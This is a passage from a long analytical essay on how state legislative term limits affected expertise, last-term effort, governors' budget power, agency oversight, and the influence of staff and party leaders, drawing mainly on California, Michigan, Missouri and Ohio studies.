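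Legislators are supposed to check how state agencies carry out the law, but the team found that members spent much less time on this after term limits took effect. Wayne State University (2010) quoted Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson as saying that many of those elected under term limits "don't even realize this is part of their job". She blamed the short time that members have to learn and the lack of veterans to teach them. A newcomer in a legislature without term limits may know just as little, but she can learn by watching a colleague who has questioned the prisons department for fifteen years.

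The team also asked members of Michigan's lower house who their friends were, who had influence and whom they consulted on policy. *Democracy Among Strangers* (Sarbaugh-Thompson, Thompson and colleagues, 2006) uses the answers to map the connections among members over several years. After term limits, more of the advice flowed through a few prominent people. Members had fewer relationships across party lines, and their friendships depended more on which part of the state they came from.

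A hub forms easily when members don't know one another. A member who has served for ten years knows which colleagues really understand school funding. A newcomer can't tell, so she asks the person everyone else asks. That person may give good advice, but Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues warn that he can also decide what much of the chamber hears. Fewer friendships across the parties make this worse, because a member loses the colleagues most likely to tell her what is wrong with her own party's bill.

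Members also changed their outside sources of guidance. Local officials were important before the limits, but the interest groups that recruit candidates became key afterwards, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018). For bills in committee, members said they relied on organised groups and lobbyists, party staff, agency officials and the legislature's nonpartisan staff.

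Other states probably lost less expertise than Michigan, whose limits the Citizens Research Council describes as the shortest and strictest in the country at the time. The council also accepts that nobody can isolate the effect of the limits from everything else that changed. Over that period, income per person in Michigan fell from above the national average to below it, which would have made governing harder for experienced legislators too.

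### Effort in the last term

Term limits can also lead members who know the job well to do less of it. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, compiled about 780,000 bills, more than 16 million roll-call votes and the records of roughly 6,000 legislators in states with limits of three terms or more. They found that members who could not seek re-election sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes.

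They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each member's activity in her final permitted term with the change among other legislators in the same chamber. Simply comparing members in their last term with everyone else could give the wrong answer, because voters have already removed some of the weaker members by then.

Fouirnaies and Hall use a small model to explain the problem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all newcomers are competent. Competent members always get good results when they try and get them 70 per cent of the time when they don't. Other members never get good results. Voters re-elect only the competent members, who stop trying once they can't run again. Good results then come from 50 per cent of first-term members and 70 per cent of last-term members, so performance seems to improve by 20 points in the last term. Yet every re-elected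 member's success rate has fallen by 30 points, from 100 per cent to 70. Researchers can see this fall only by comparing each member's last term with that same member's first.

This is a last-term effect and not a sign of inexperience, because members have the most experience in their last term. Other details in the study suggest that the cause is losing the prospect of re-election. The drop in bill sponsorship was concentrated in states with lifetime limits. Where members could return after a break, the drop was much larger among those who never ran again than among those who did, even though both groups had served the same number of years. Some legislators reached a consecutive limit more than once, and their activity fell most the final time.

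These measures are crude. Fewer bills may be no loss to anyone, and party leaders often decide who sits on which committee, so some of the drop in committee work may come from leaders giving seats to members who could serve longer. Missed votes are harder to excuse. Fouirnaies and Hall found no change in how liberal or conservative members' votes were, and in the four states with usable budget estimates, members in their last term were no more careful with public money. That counts against the view of supporters such as George Will, who expected members to act more responsibly once they had no career in the chamber to protect.

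The study also points to a drawback of term limits that opponents rarely mention. Legislators who stayed until the cap had been more productive in their first term than those who left sooner, so term limits remove people who are, on average, better than those who would have left anyway. In the four-term example, 17 per cent of members are in their last permitted term at any time and 34 per cent are in their first. A legislature can therefore suffer from the inexperience of its first-term members and neglect by its last-term members at the same time.

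### Whether the lost experience was replaced

Much of the expertise stayed in the legislature, as supporters of term limits can point out, but it became concentrated in the senates. Lower-house members who reached their cap often moved to the senate, while few senators moved the other way. Cain and Kousser report that the share of California senators who had served in the Assembly rose from 65 per cent in 1989 to 90 per cent in 2001. In Missouri in 2004, 65 per cent of senators had more than seven years of experience in either chamber, compared with only 10 per cent of lower-house members.

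California's senators partly made up for this by rewriting the Assembly's bills, but they did not screen them more strictly. Senate committees stopped 13.0 per cent of Assembly bills before term limits and 6.3 per cent afterwards, even though the Assembly was sending over more unfinished work. Alexandar found in *Citizen Legislators or Political Musical Chairs?* that about twenty years after Proposition 140, California's legislators had less state legislative experience than their predecessors, even though some members had moved between the chambers. Many members who reached their limit had taken their knowledge to other public offices, where it may have been useful but did not help the legislature.

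A more ambitious reply is that newcomers know things that career legislators don't. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, asks whether a member of an education committee should have more experience of the legislature or of schools. The question is fair, and leaders of the California Assembly seem to have considered it too when they made a chiropractor chair of the health committee and put lawyers in charge of the judiciary committee. One of those lawyers was Escutia, whose committee stopped less than half the share of bills that Fenton's had. Her legal training may have improved the bills in ways that the share of bills stopped doesn't measure, but it did not lead to stricter screening.

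The reply also depends on term limits bringing in different kinds of people, and there is little sign that they did. Richardson and colleagues cite research by Carey, Niemi and Powell, published in 1998 and 2000, which found no significant difference in occupation or education between legislators in states with and without limits. The backgrounds of California's newcomers did change, but not as supporters had hoped. The share who had worked as legislative staff fell from 40 per cent in the 1980s to 16 per cent in the 1990s, while the share who had held local office rose from 52 to 64 per cent. Local office is useful preparation, but one member who arrived with seven years of experience of local budgets still found the state's budget overwhelming.

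Supporters have a stronger case when they say that long service doesn't guarantee knowledge. Before the limits, Californian chairs had spent less time on their committees than people in the capital believed. When Lockyer took over the labour committee, he had spent seven years in the Assembly but had never sat on that committee. It still stopped more bills under him than under Steinberg. This suggests that general experience of how bills progress and how colleagues behave may matter more than years spent on one subject, although one chair's record isn't enough to prove it. It also suggests that a legislature might lose its longest-serving members without much harm, provided it kept enough mid-career members.

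Most of the evidence of harm comes from the first years after the limits took effect, and legislatures have had time to adjust since then. *Testing the Limit* (Butcher 2020) compared term-limited states about two decades on, using 101 interviews with legislators and records of bills and budgets, and concluded that legislatures had changed but had largely adapted. This is the best reason to doubt that the early results in California and Michigan are permanent. But adaptation cannot give members more years in office. In the four-term example, average prior service stays at 2.5 years for as long as the cap lasts, so expertise can recover only if members learn faster or draw on the knowledge of people who are not members.

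## Whether governors and state agencies gained power

Term limits take knowledge out of a legislature but not out of the executive branch, so opponents predicted that governors and state agencies would gain power. Of their predictions about who would gain, this is the best supported, because surveys, budget records and interviews all broadly agree with it. The evidence is clearer for governors than for agencies, and the most detailed evidence comes from California.

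Governors were already strong before term limits. Cain and Kousser point out that, besides having the veto and the first say on the budget, a governor is better known than any legislator and speaks with a single voice. A legislature can offset these advantages only if its members spend time rewriting the budget and finding out what the agencies are doing. Under term limits, members may know too little to do this well, or may not bother because they will soon leave. Some also have a reason to please the governor. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* notes that many term-limited legislators hope for a top job in state government when they have to leave office.

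### What legislators and other insiders reported

Carey, Niemi and Powell surveyed legislators in all 50 states just as the limits began to take effect. Their book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures* (2000), draws on answers from nearly 3,000 members and interviews with 22 legislative leaders in four states with limits. Power seemed to be moving from majority-party leaders to governors, and possibly to legislative staff. Few members had yet reached a limit, so lost expertise can't explain much of this shift.

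In 2002, when limits had started removing members in 11 states, the same three researchers and Gary Moncrief again surveyed legislators in all 50 states. They asked about legislators' work and priorities, and how much influence other people had over what the legislature did. They compared the answers from states with and without limits. Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, a set of student notes on a 2003 draft of the study, gives the response rate as 40 per cent, or roughly 2,950 of the country's 7,382 legislators. In 2006, Pew Charitable Trusts reported 3,500 responses, apparently to the same survey. By either count, more than half of all legislators did not answer.

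Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) published the final results in an article subtitled *A New Survey of the 50 States*. They concluded that term limits increase the power of both governors and the bureaucracy over legislation. Majority-party leaders and committee chairs lost influence.

The notes on the draft differ from the published article on the bureaucracy, listing it among the groups whose influence was about the same with or without term limits. The published article should settle the point because it is the researchers' final analysis and was peer-reviewed, and Niemi repeated its finding in his 2011 review with Rulison. But the discrepancy suggests that the result for agencies was less robust than the result for governors, which appears in both versions.

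Wikisum's notes also raise two objections to the survey, one of which is that the states may have differed from the start. If voters tended to adopt limits where governors already dominated, legislators there would rate their governors as powerful whatever effect the limits had. This objection is partly answered by the surveys of staff, lobbyists and reporters about changes in their own legislature, because a governor who had always been strong would not count as a change. Niemi and Rulison report that these observers also said governors and civil servants had more influence in states with limits.

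The other objection is that legislators may have repeated what the public debate had led them to expect. But opponents of term limits had predicted just as loudly that lobbyists would gain power, and according to the notes on the draft, legislators did not report that. If legislators were only repeating predictions, they would probably have repeated that one too.

### Why an impatient legislature gets less

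Kousser's 2005 book explains how term limits could help a governor even if nobody in the legislature is careless or corrupt. Wikisum's *Kousser* outlines the argument, though it is another set of student notes whose accuracy the site's owner doesn't vouch for. Kousser treats the budget as a game in which two players divide a dollar. Both lose something if they delay, and the player who minds delay less can hold out for a larger share. Term limits make legislators less patient, since each has only a few sessions to achieve anything. They also make legislators worse at judging how long the governor is willing to wait.

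The standard alternating-offers formula from game theory shows how much patience can matter. The governor first proposes a split. If the legislature refuses, it makes a counter-offer in the next round, and the two sides take turns until they agree. Let G be the governor's patience and L the legislature's, each measured as the value today of a dollar agreed one round later. If G is 0.95, each round of delay reduces a deal's value to the governor by 5%.

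Neither side offers more than it has to. Suppose that the governor gets a share *x* whenever he makes the offer, and the legislature gets *y* whenever it does. The governor needs to leave the legislature only what it could gain by waiting a round, so 1 − *x* = L*y*. In the same way, the legislature needs to leave the governor only G*x*, so *y* = 1 − G*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives the governor's share:

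*x* = (1 − L) / (1 − GL)

The legislature gets the rest. These invented values show what happens when one side or both become less patient:

| Governor's patience (G) | Legislature's patience (L) | Governor's share | Legislature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77% | 23% |

If the governor is patient and makes the first offer, cutting the legislature's patience from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces its share from 31 per cent to 7 per cent. The formula gives a similar drop, from 34 per cent to 12 per cent, if the legislature goes first. States divide power over the budget differently, and Butcher uses separate models for states where the governor proposes the budget and states where the two branches share the task.

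In the standard formula, each side knows exactly how patient the other is, so they settle at once. In Kousser's own model, the legislature has to estimate the governor's patience, and inexperienced members do this poorly. If the legislature's patience is 0.9 and the governor's is 0.8, the formula gives the legislature 64 per cent. If legislative leaders think the governor's patience is 0.95, they may settle for 31 per cent. If they underestimate it, they may demand too much and cause a long delay. Training or an experienced adviser might correct these errors, but neither would make a member with two sessions left more willing to wait.

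Cain and Kousser heard both parts of the argument from insiders in California. A legislative staff member who had worked in the executive branch said that Willie Brown, the Assembly's long-serving speaker, could hold his own against governors, but that leaders who changed every few years could not. Another staff member said that members without time for larger projects were "much more susceptible to getting picked off with pork", meaning that a governor could buy their support with spending in their districts. In the first national survey, however, respondents in states with limits reported spending less time securing projects for their districts, which gives some reason to doubt the second claim.

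Testing the model on real budgets also requires an extra assumption. In the standard formula, the governor's first offer already includes the legislature's share, so even a strong legislature accepts it unchanged. Real governors usually propose something closer to their own wishes and make concessions later. The number of changes to the governor's proposal is a fair measure of the legislature's strength only if governors leave about as much room for concessions after term limits as before.

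### Changes to governors' budgets

Cain and Kousser compared the budget that California's governor proposed each January with the final version, line by line. In 1980, for example, Governor Jerry Brown asked for about $1.78 million for teaching at a state law school, and the final budget included about $1.98 million, which they counted as a change of roughly $200,000. They added up all such changes, whether increases or cuts, and divided the total by final spending to get the share of the budget that had changed.

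They looked at spending on health care, higher education and business services, where officials had real choices. Prison spending, by contrast, mostly depended on the number of prisoners. They took one budget from each of the four sessions they had used to study bill screening, so the budgets were also matched by party control.

| Budget year | Governor | Share changed, all three areas | Health care | Higher education | Business services |
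|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 (before) | Democrat | 19.5% | 31.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| 2000–01 (after) | Democrat | 8.4% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 17.9% |
| 1987–88 (before) | Republican | 14.4% | 21.2% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| 1997–98 (after) | Republican | 6.8% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 13.6% |

In both pairs, the share of the budget that the legislature changed fell by more than half. If it had changed the same share of the 2000–01 budget as of the 1980–81 budget, it would have changed about $2.2 billion more.

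However, the whole decline comes from health care. Changes to higher education rose slightly in both pairs, and changes to the tiny business services budget roughly doubled. Without health care, the share that changed rose from 7.7 to 8.2 per cent under Democratic governors and from 9.2 to 10.0 per cent under Republican ones. A legislature that had become a weaker bargainer should have made fewer changes to higher education too. Health budgets may be so complicated that inexperience matters more there. Alternatively, something else about health care may have changed between the 1980s and the late 1990s, in which case the figures are weak evidence about the effect of term limits.

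The legislature changed the budget more in years when state spending was growing quickly, perhaps because there was more spare money to argue over. Cain and Kousser allowed for this by pairing years with roughly similar growth. In one pair, spending grew by 13.3 per cent in 1980–81 and 17.4 per cent in 2000–01. In the other, it grew by 4.8 and 7.7 per cent.

Their measure also counts the governor's May revisions as the legislature's work. California's governor revises the January proposal each May, when the state knows how much tax has come in. They found that these revisions were about the same size in the two Republican years, but in the Democratic pair the revision changed total proposed spending by 0.2 per cent before the limits and by 13.7 per cent after them. The larger revision should have made the later legislature look more active, so its real influence may have fallen by more than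 the table shows.

The California evidence alone can't establish that term limits were the cause, because Proposition 140 cut the legislature's budget and staff at the same time. Kousser studied six states, including California. After term limits, legislatures in Colorado, Maine and Oregon also made fewer changes to their governors' budgets, while the legislature's influence grew in Illinois and New Mexico, which had no limits. A national trend would have affected all six states, so this comparison is the best evidence that the limits themselves weakened legislatures. However, the sample is small, and only two of the states had no limits.

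The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) reached the same conclusion after three years of research with two partner organisations. In four in-depth case studies, legislators made many fewer changes to governors' budgets once term limits had taken effect, Pew reported. Karl Kurtz, one of the lead researchers, said the shift in power was clearest in the budget but was "not the end of the world for legislatures", which still had substantial resources and powers.

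These case studies add less evidence than they seem to, because some of the same people worked on them. Kousser and John Straayer wrote the budget chapter of *Institutional Change in American Politics* (2007), which Kurtz, Cain and Niemi edited from the project. Niemi and Rulison quote its conclusion that budget records show a "significant erosion of legislative independence". Legislators' organisations also have an interest in showing that term limits do harm.

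However, a pilot study for Cain and Kousser's project found no clear effect of term limits on the broad division of California's budget. In it, Kang compared how much governors proposed for each broad programme area with the amounts in the final budgets over 20 years. Cain and Kousser set this result aside because legislators do much of their work in the details, and a committee can rewrite a health programme without changing its total cost. That is a good reason to look at individual budget lines. But Kang's study covered many more budgets than the four in the table, and it suggests that the legislature kept its influence over how money was divided among broad programme areas.

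### How closely legislators check agencies

An agency can gain power by influencing what the law says or by escaping scrutiny of how it carries out the law. Term limits could weaken that scrutiny even where legislators are experienced, because an agency that dislikes a legislator's instruction can delay until that legislator leaves. One California senator who chaired a committee told the researchers, "The bureaucracies know that they can wait us out."

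Most oversight happens in phone calls and conversations, which leave no public record. Cain and Kousser counted two kinds that do leave one, the requests for information that the legislature sends agencies with each year's budget and its orders for state auditors to investigate an agency. The counts begin before 1990, so they show separately what happened when Proposition 140 passed and when newcomers replaced the veterans.

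| Yearly average | Before Proposition 140 | After it passed, with veterans still serving | After newcomers replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 199.2 | 118.8 | 120.7 |
| Audit reports | 45.5 | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| Departments audited | 33.9 | 23.8 | 26.6 |

Requests for information fell by 40 per cent as soon as voters approved the limits. Inexperience can't explain the drop, because the legislature still had plenty of members who knew how to make these requests. Cain and Kousser think veterans lost interest in dull work once they knew they would not be there to see the results. The staff cuts are another possible cause, because they fell most heavily on the nonpartisan experts who help with this work.

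Audits, by contrast, fell while the veterans were waiting to leave and then recovered almost completely, so newcomers evidently learned to use them. But the later audits covered fewer departments, and the share finished in time to influence the next budget fell from 58.8 to 44.5 per cent, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Numbers don't measure whether legislators ask good questions. A former Assembly staff member who had moved to the executive branch said that members did not know when to call an agency and when to call the legislature's own analysts, so they "grill the wrong people for the wrong information during hearings". Researchers found a similar lack of knowledge among legislators in Michigan, many of whom no longer saw oversight as part of their job.

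Legislatures under term limits can still catch serious wrongdoing, and California's did so in 2000. After an earthquake in 1994, many homeowners complained that insurers had mishandled their claims. Officials at the state's insurance department recommended fines of more than $3 billion, but the insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush, fined only one company, for $100,000. That company and two others gave $11 million to a foundation, which spent $3 million on television announcements featuring Quackenbush. Committees in both houses held hearings, and he resigned.

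Cain and Kousser doubt that a legislature could count on repeating this success. The investigation began when a member of the public phoned a Senate committee to ask who was paying for the announcements, and a newspaper reporter uncovered much of the story. Several of the leading legislators had learned the job before the limits took effect. Jackie Speier, who chaired the Senate's insurance committee, had spent ten years in the Assembly, and Fred Keeley had worked for years as a legislative staffer before his election. The Assembly's speaker also paid for outside lawyers and investigators. Some newer members did well too, so experience was not the only factor.

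Supporters of term limits can reply that long-serving legislators also neglect oversight. *Legislative Policy Making in the American States* cites research suggesting that careerism may weaken legislatures' influence over agencies, because members focused on re-election have little reason to spend time on oversight. Voters rarely reward a legislator for checking whether a programme works. But term limits don't remove that problem for members who plan to run for another office, and they take away a veteran's other reason to check, that she will have to deal with the programme for years.

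Some legislatures have handed part of the job of overseeing agencies to permanent bodies. Pew reported that two years after voters approved term limits, Florida's legislature set up its own office to review agencies, and that Maine's later followed its example. Such an office can keep a record of what an agency promised, but legislators still have to read its reports and act on them.

### Who asks whom for information

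If inexperienced legislators depend on agencies for knowledge, they should ask agencies for it more often than experienced legislators do. To test this, Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms*, used a nationwide survey she sent in 2016 to 793 heads of state agencies that dealt with education, economic development, the environment and energy, or social services. She received 110 complete replies, 40 from states with term limits.

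Hardwick asked how often the agency heads had any direct contact with legislators, how often they asked legislators for information or ideas, and how often legislators asked them. She scored the answers from 0 for "never" to 3 for at least weekly.

Agency heads in states with limits reported somewhat less contact of any kind, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Hardwick controlled for factors such as the size of the agency and the professionalism of the legislature. Agency heads in these states also asked legislators for information less often (an average score of 0.78, compared with 1.31 elsewhere). Hardwick had expected this, because legislators who know less have less to offer. But legislators also asked agencies for information less often (1.16 compared with 1.60), and she had expected the opposite. Both differences in requests for information remained after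 she controlled for other factors.

This fits poorly with the opponents' account of how agencies gain power. In that account, a new committee chair doesn't understand the prisons budget, so she asks the prisons agency and accepts what it tells her. Hardwick's results suggest that she may not ask, perhaps because she relies on someone else or doesn't know enough to see what she should ask. The agency then has less chance to shape her decisions about the law, but more freedom to run its prisons as it likes. An earlier study by Kelleher and Yackee, which Hardwick cites, found that agency officials thought outsiders had more influence over an agency when they had more frequent contact with it. If they are right, legislators who stop asking questions also give up influence over the agency.

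The study is too small to be strong evidence. Only about one in seven of the agency heads gave complete replies, all at a single point in time, so any differences between the states may predate the limits. The survey also measured how often people asked for information but not how useful it was, and one long conversation with an official could shape a bill more than a weekly email.

Other research that Hardwick reviews is mixed on how agencies influence the law itself. Kroeger (2022) found that a larger share of bills came from agencies where term limits or a lack of resources constrained the legislature. That supports the opponents, since an agency that drafts a bill chooses the text that the legislature starts from. But Vakilifathi (2019) found that legislatures with term limits wrote laws that left agencies less discretion, according to the fuller of Hardwick's two descriptions (in the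 other, discretion increased). A legislator who knows she will be gone when an agency carries out her law has a reason to spell out what it must do. Detailed laws could make up for some of the lost oversight until circumstances change and the laws need amending.

### Governors with term limits of their own

Nearly three-quarters of states also limit how long a governor may serve, usually to two consecutive terms, according to Niemi and Rulison. A governor limited to two four-year terms has no more time in office than a legislator with an eight-year cap, so if short careers weaken legislators, they should weaken governors too.

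The bargaining formula gives the same result. When the legislature's patience is 0.6, lowering the governor's patience from 0.95 to 0.8 raises the legislature's share from 7 to 23 per cent. A governor near the end of his last term may also lose other politicians' cooperation, because they expect to deal with his successor soon.

Niemi and Rulison suggest several reasons governors may still cope better than legislators. Governors work full time and have a large staff of their own, while legislators must share theirs. Governors probably arrive with more political experience and may learn the job faster. They also don't have to coordinate a large chamber of newcomers before making an offer.

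Term limits may change how governors use their power. Cockerham, a political scientist at Florida State University, studied when governors bargain with the legislature and when they act without it. Governors learn to bargain through practice, and they have more reason to stay on good terms with legislators if they expect to work with them for years. These two influences are hard to separate among governors with a two-term limit, because their remaining time shrinks with every year of experience. Cockerham separated them by including governors who faced no limit. She found that governors acted alone less often when they had more experience and when they could stay in office longer. If a state limits the terms of both governors and legislators, its governor may therefore be less inclined to negotiate, and the legislature may be less able to make him do so.

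Career officials have no term limits. The agency heads in Hardwick's survey had worked in their state for an average of 17 years, about twice as long as most governors may serve in a row. Governors had appointed 38 per cent of them, so a new governor could replace some, but the staff below them would mostly remain. A new governor has much the same problem as a new committee chair. The governor has the formal authority to change how the prisons agency works but has to learn how it works from the people who run it.

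## Whether legislative staff and party leaders gained power

Opponents of term limits expected the long-serving staff who advise legislators to gain power as experienced members left. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that governors gained power. It suggests that partisan staff, who work for party leaders, gained much more influence than nonpartisan expert staff did. The evidence on party leaders is contradictory, partly because a leader can gain new powers and still have less time to use them.

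### How staff could gain influence

Nonpartisan central staff serve all members, partisan caucus staff serve one party or its leader, and personal staff serve a single member. Missouri, for example, has had nonpartisan bill drafters since the 1940s and nonpartisan researchers and budget analysts since the 1970s. Some jobs fall between these types, such as California's committee consultants, who are experts on their committee's subject and generally less partisan than personal aides, but whom legislators can dismiss.

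Any of these people could gain influence by teaching newcomers. A member who doesn't know how to move a bill out of committee will ask someone, and may go on to ask the same person about larger matters. Staff can also frame the options. California's consultants write an analysis of each bill that covers its contents, history, supporters and opponents, and the arguments on each side. Cain and Kousser note that busy legislators often rely on these summaries, so a consultant who leaves out an argument may keep them from hearing it. Staff may also be the only people who remember why a programme exists. If a new member wants to abolish a grant to rural hospitals, an analyst who worked on the original law can choose whether to tell her what problem it was meant to solve.

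All this assumes that staff stay when members leave, and many don't. A departing member's personal aides need a new employer, and a new party leader may bring in her own team. The Wilson Quarterly, summarising a 2006 article by the journalist Alan Greenblatt, reported that staff turnover is often as high as legislators' turnover. Greenblatt found little evidence that staff had used the departures to impose their own views on inexperienced members.

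### What surveys and interviews found about staff

The two national surveys of legislators give little support to the claim that staff gained power. In the first, conducted in 1995, Carey and colleagues found only a possible gain. If staff gained power because legislatures lost expertise, the gain should have been clearer in the second survey, after limits had begun removing members. But Carey, Niemi and colleagues did not name staff among the groups that gained power when they summarised that survey, and Wikisum's student notes on an earlier draft put staff among the groups whose position was about the same with or without limits.

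A study of Ohio suggests that a national average might hide opposite changes among different kinds of staff. In *Assessing Legislative Term Limits in Ohio*, Green, Marquette and Farmer asked 295 observers of the state's legislature which groups had gained or lost influence under term limits. The respondents included former members, staff, lobbyists and journalists.

| Group in Ohio's legislature | Observers who saw a gain | Observers who saw a loss |
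|---|---|---|
| Partisan staff | 70% | 5% |
| Party caucuses | 57% | 15% |
| Members' personal staff | 53% | 7% |
| Legislative leaders as a group | 36% | 33% |
| Committees | 21% | 24% |
| Nonpartisan staff | 20% | 25% |

According to interviews, new members relied on the leaders of the two chambers and their partisan staffs for policy advice, and asked their own aides about procedure. The nonpartisan experts, who could have helped with both, did not gain power from the newcomers' inexperience.

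Richardson and colleagues heard something similar in Missouri. They concluded that partisan staff had gained the most, while nonpartisan staff had become a more important source of help with procedure. One partisan aide described repeatedly questioning a bill's sponsor before a debate so that the member could answer every objection. The aide said that staff now had much more power, "which is very nerve wracking". A nonpartisan staff member said that new legislators asked more questions than their predecessors, but that many were of the "Where's the bathroom?" type and few were about policy. The staff member thought their policy was "coming from somewhere else".

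A veteran Missouri lobbyist complained that partisan staff had become "less experienced and more powerful". If he was right, their power can't come from knowledge. It may come from speaking for the party leader, whose help new members need, or from telling those members how to vote when they have no time to read the bill.

These results are less secure than the findings about governors. Of the Ohio observers, 81 per cent rated term limits negatively, and some were staff describing their own importance. Partisan staffs in Missouri began to grow in the late 1990s, before the largest departures. Republicans then won the state Senate in 2001 and the lower house in 2003, after about half a century of Democratic control, so the new majority might have wanted more partisan aides even without term limits. Researchers also used budget records to study governors, but an analyst's advice to a committee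 chair usually leaves no comparable record.

### Proposition 140's cut to California's staff

Cain and Kousser report that Proposition 140, besides limiting terms, forced California's legislature to cut its annual spending from $214 million to $167.5 million (22 per cent). Supporters had promised voters that the cut would remove "political staffers" and reduce patronage.

The legislature chose what to cut and mostly protected the political staff. Three offices of policy experts lost between a third and all of their positions. The Assembly Office of Research closed. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises both houses on the budget, stopped estimating the cost of bills before they reached the committees that approve spending. Total staff fell by only 12.5 per cent between 1988 and 1996, but this understates the loss, because many of those who left were the most senior and best paid.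 Ken Emanuels, a lobbyist, said that the Assembly had replaced experienced policy staff with cheaper newcomers, mostly from political campaigns.

Because Proposition 140 cut legislative staff as well as limiting terms, it is hard to tell what term limits alone did in California. Committees there stopped fewer bills after the limits, and legislators asked agencies for less information. Both changes could have happened because members knew less, because they had fewer experts to help them, or because inexperienced members needed those experts more than veterans would have. Comparing California before and after 1990 can't separate these causes. The finding that legislatures made fewer changes to governors' budgets is stronger evidence about term limits, because it also appeared in three states where Proposition 140 did not apply.

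The two houses responded differently to the cut, which offers a partial test. Senate leaders told new committee chairs they could not dismiss any consultants for six months and could then remove only one. One senator, who had kept the existing staff on all three committees she had chaired, doubted she would have been given the post if she had wanted to replace them. The Senate also tended to match its most experienced consultants with its newest chairs. Assembly chairs had more freedom to choose their own staff. The average tenure of chief committee consultants fell in the Assembly from 8.7 years in 1989 to 4 in 2000, and rose in the Senate from 5.3 years in 1990 to 7.8 in 2000.

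Screening of bills weakened by almost the same proportion in both houses. If the loss of committee staff had caused this, the decline should have been much smaller in the Senate than in the Assembly. So experienced committee staff were not enough to preserve screening, even in the house with the more experienced members. One possible reason is that consultants can point out a bad bill but can't vote against it, and senators close to leaving may have been reluctant to offend a colleague. Another is that both houses had lost help from the central offices.

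### Whether party leaders lost influence

Carey, Niemi and colleagues report that majority-party leaders and committee chairs both lost influence in the second national survey, but for different reasons. According to Wikisum's notes on the draft, the leaders lost it first. That order makes sense, since a leader's threats and promises lose value as soon as everyone knows when she must leave, while a chair's expertise is lost only when a newcomer takes over the committee.

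Leaders serve for less time under term limits. California's Assembly had five speakers between 1961 and 1995, and another five between December 1996 and early 2004. The Wilson Quarterly reported that newly elected members of Florida's lower house had begun choosing the speaker who would lead them five years later. A former California speaker told Cain and Kousser that short tenures were a return to normal, because nearly all speakers before the 1960s had served two years or less. Cain and Kousser agreed with his history but noted that the legislature was also less able to stand up to governors and lobbyists then.

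Campaign donations are another measure of leaders' power, because donors who want something from the legislature are thought to give most to the people who can deliver it. In *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures* (2006), Apollonio and La Raja compared donations, adjusted for inflation and district population, in four states with limits and four without, two of which had adopted limits and then lost them. After term limits took effect, the gap between what party leaders and ordinary members received narrowed, which suggests that leaders had lost power. The change was weaker in the upper houses, where more of the experienced members now served.

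Cain and Kousser found the opposite in California's Assembly, one of the chambers in the eight-state study. They left out money that leaders passed to other candidates, because a member who needs such help is usually in a weak position.

| Share of donations to winning Assembly candidates | 1988 (before limits) | 1998 (after limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | 15% | 22% |
| Other party leaders | 3% | 4% |
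| Committee chairs | 28% | 30% |
| All other members | 55% | 44% |

The top leaders' share rose even though Willie Brown, whom the campaign for Proposition 140 had attacked as a dictator, had left. Committee chairs did not fall behind either. The eight-state result is stronger evidence about term limits in general because it includes states without them. But Apollonio and La Raja had data on only one election before the limits and one after for each state, and in Maine and Florida the two were two years apart.

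Donors may also give to a leader because she will help decide who gets elected, so donations may not measure her influence over laws. Term limits leave more seats without an incumbent, and parties need money to contest them. Green and colleagues found that Ohio's leaders and party caucuses became more involved in recruiting candidates, raising funds and running campaigns. Members who owe a leader their seats may then follow her lead.

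In Missouri, the speaker of the lower house seems to have gained power. Catherine Hanaway, who became speaker in 2003, had helped to organise and pay for Republican campaigns, and one person told Richardson and colleagues that some fifty members "all figured they owed her". Another said she had triple the power of an earlier speaker who was notorious for his strength. Her chamber gained influence over the more experienced Senate, the governor and state agencies, contrary to what most opponents of term limits had predicted. Richardson and colleagues thought the gain was unlikely to last, and that the new majority's clear programme and its conflict with a Democratic governor had contributed to it.

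A legislature can be weak even when its speaker is powerful. In 2003, Missouri's lower house had a leader who could say no to the governor, yet it proposed replacing each state department's detailed budget with a single sum of money. This would have cut spending by about $700 million, but it would also have let officials decide how to spend the rest, weakening one of the legislature's main means of controlling the governor's departments. More experienced senators preferred the detailed budget.

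### Why formal powers and influence can diverge

Shay, in a study of the formal powers of state speakers, suggests that term limits might strengthen the office because members who face short careers may delegate more to the speaker. A veteran can build alliances over many years and may not want a speaker who can overrule her. A newcomer with six years to pass a few bills has less time to build alliances, and may prefer one person who can settle disputes, assign members to committees and get bills to a vote. She also has less to fear from a speaker who will soon leave.

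This mechanism is compatible with the survey finding that leaders lost influence. Formal powers are rights written into a chamber's rules, but influence also depends on what other people expect a leader to do with them. If a chamber gives its speaker the right to appoint every committee chair, her formal power grows. But if she must leave after this session, she can no longer win votes by promising posts in the next one. A count of her powers would then show a gain even if members reported that her influence had fallen. As a California assemblywoman told the researchers, speakers "have to be around to be able to enforce".

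Leaders can also gain influence without any change in the rules, as Hanaway did through campaign help. But her influence was brief. She chose to run for secretary of state in 2004 although she was still eligible for another term in the house. A legislative staff member explained that if she had waited two more years, there would have been almost no statewide office for her to seek.

Ohio's results look contradictory for much the same reason. The observers were almost evenly divided on whether leaders as a group had gained power, and more of them thought members had become less willing to follow leaders on the floor than thought members had become more willing. Yet Green and colleagues concluded from other evidence that the speaker and the Senate president had come to dominate the legislative process. The top few leaders may have taken power from the leaders below them. A speaker can also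 control which bills reach a vote and still find it harder to win those votes.

When leaders serve short tenures, their own staff can also gain influence. Tim Hodson, a longtime observer of California's legislature, said that some people in the speaker's office had stayed through three speakers in a row because everyone recognised that "We can't run the railroad without these people". He compared them to mandarins, the permanent officials of imperial China. Their experience made each change of speaker smoother, but it also meant that new speakers had to learn the office from people who had already run it for earlier speakers.

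### Whether nonpartisan staff threaten elected members or support them

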